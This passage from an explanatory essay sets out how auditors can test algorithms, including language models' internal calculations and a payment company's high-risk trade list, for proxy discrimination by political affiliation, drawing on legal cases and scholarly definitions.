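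Few US laws would require such a search for the sake of political fairness, but the results can still be useful evidence. If a company knows of an equally accurate model with a much smaller political gap and rejects it without a reason, an investigator should look harder at the company's motives.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model may read a whole application as text, so there may be no separate donation input to remove. An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can instead look there for signs of the applicant's politics.

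Karvonen and Marks's method for neutralising race in a model's calculations suggests a way to find proxies for politics. They derived the correction from simple artificial scenarios, but it also reduced bias in job applications that had no names and mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. This suggests that the models had treated the college as a sign of race.

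An auditor could adapt this to politics in two steps. First, the auditor would measure how the model's calculations differ between applications that openly support party A and those that openly support party B, then check whether a suspected clue, such as a donation, produces the same difference. If it does, the model associates the clue with a party. Second, the auditor would remove that difference from the calculations and check whether the decisions change. Without the second step, the auditor would know only that the model can recognise a party's supporters, not whether it uses that information in its decisions.

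Party may be harder to isolate than race or gender. Supporters of two parties may also differ in religion, region or writing style, so neutralising the difference between them might remove those influences too. This edit can also damage the model. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Is "high-risk trade" a fair explanation?

In the payment example, differences in trade account for three quarters of the gap between the parties. Whether that clears the company depends on why it classed those trades as high-risk. Similarly, a neutral rule against low-quality news could explain the unequal suspensions in the Twitter study, but that would not show that the rule was fair.

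The company argues that it is judging a business's trade, not anyone's political opinions, and that some trades are riskier than others. Some businesses sell expensive goods that thieves like to buy with stolen cards, and others take payment months before they deliver. An auditor who ignored these differences would accuse the company of political discrimination whenever one party had more supporters in those trades.

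But the company wrote the list of high-risk trades. If it included gun shops because executives disliked guns, or abortion clinics because they feared bad publicity, then comparing gun dealers only with other gun dealers would hide the decision under investigation. Jung and colleagues discuss the same problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out many Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that having a diploma had little to do with job performance. Comparing employees with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap, but only by assuming the diploma requirement was justified.

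Trade should count as an explanation for the gap only to the extent that it predicts losses. The payment company refuses 10% of A supporters in high-risk trades. Suppose its loss records would justify refusing only 5%, and that 2.5% is right for everyone else. It should then have refused 150 A supporters and 187.5 B supporters, a difference of 37.5. The other 112.5 extra refusals of B supporters, or 2.25 percentage points, would have no justification in risk. Accepting the company's list of high-risk trades at face value had instead explained 112.5 of the extra refusals and left 37.5 unexplained.

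Loss records are the most important evidence. The auditor should compare the listed trades with unlisted ones that cause similar losses. If travel agents cost the company as much per customer as gun shops but only gun shops are on the list, the company needs another explanation. The auditor should also check who added each trade, when, and on what evidence. A note citing a rise in stolen cards would support the company, but one citing "polarized" public opinion, as some banks' firearms policies did, would count against it.

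The company may not need the trade category. If it can predict losses equally well from each applicant's own record of disputed payments, a blanket rule penalises careful gun dealers for no benefit. New businesses have no such record, so the category might still be reasonable for them.

Real losses do not always rule out proxy discrimination. Suppose opponents of an abortion clinic donate to it and then dispute the charges to cause trouble. The clinic would cost the payment company money, but because of politics. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a narrower legal definition, from the scholars Prince and Schwarcz, that addresses this kind of case. Under their definition, proxy discrimination occurs only when an input predicts the outcome because of its link to the protected trait. Refusing the clinic would arguably qualify. Refusing a gun shop that has high losses because thieves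 want its goods would not, even if most gun dealers supported one party, though it could still be indirect discrimination.

People have to judge whether the company should bear the cost of attacks on the clinic, because that question can't be answered with statistics. Datta and colleagues leave this kind of question to human judgment, since a business need can sometimes justify using a proxy. The company could reasonably try less drastic protections, such as delaying payouts or blocking people who file false disputes, before closing the clinic's account. Otherwise, anyone willing to cause enough trouble could get a political opponent excluded.

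No published loss figures seem to settle the question for gun shops or abortion clinics in general. But payment companies have their own records and can reasonably be expected to produce them. If a company cannot show that a trade on its list causes higher losses, the auditor should not use that trade to explain away a political gap.
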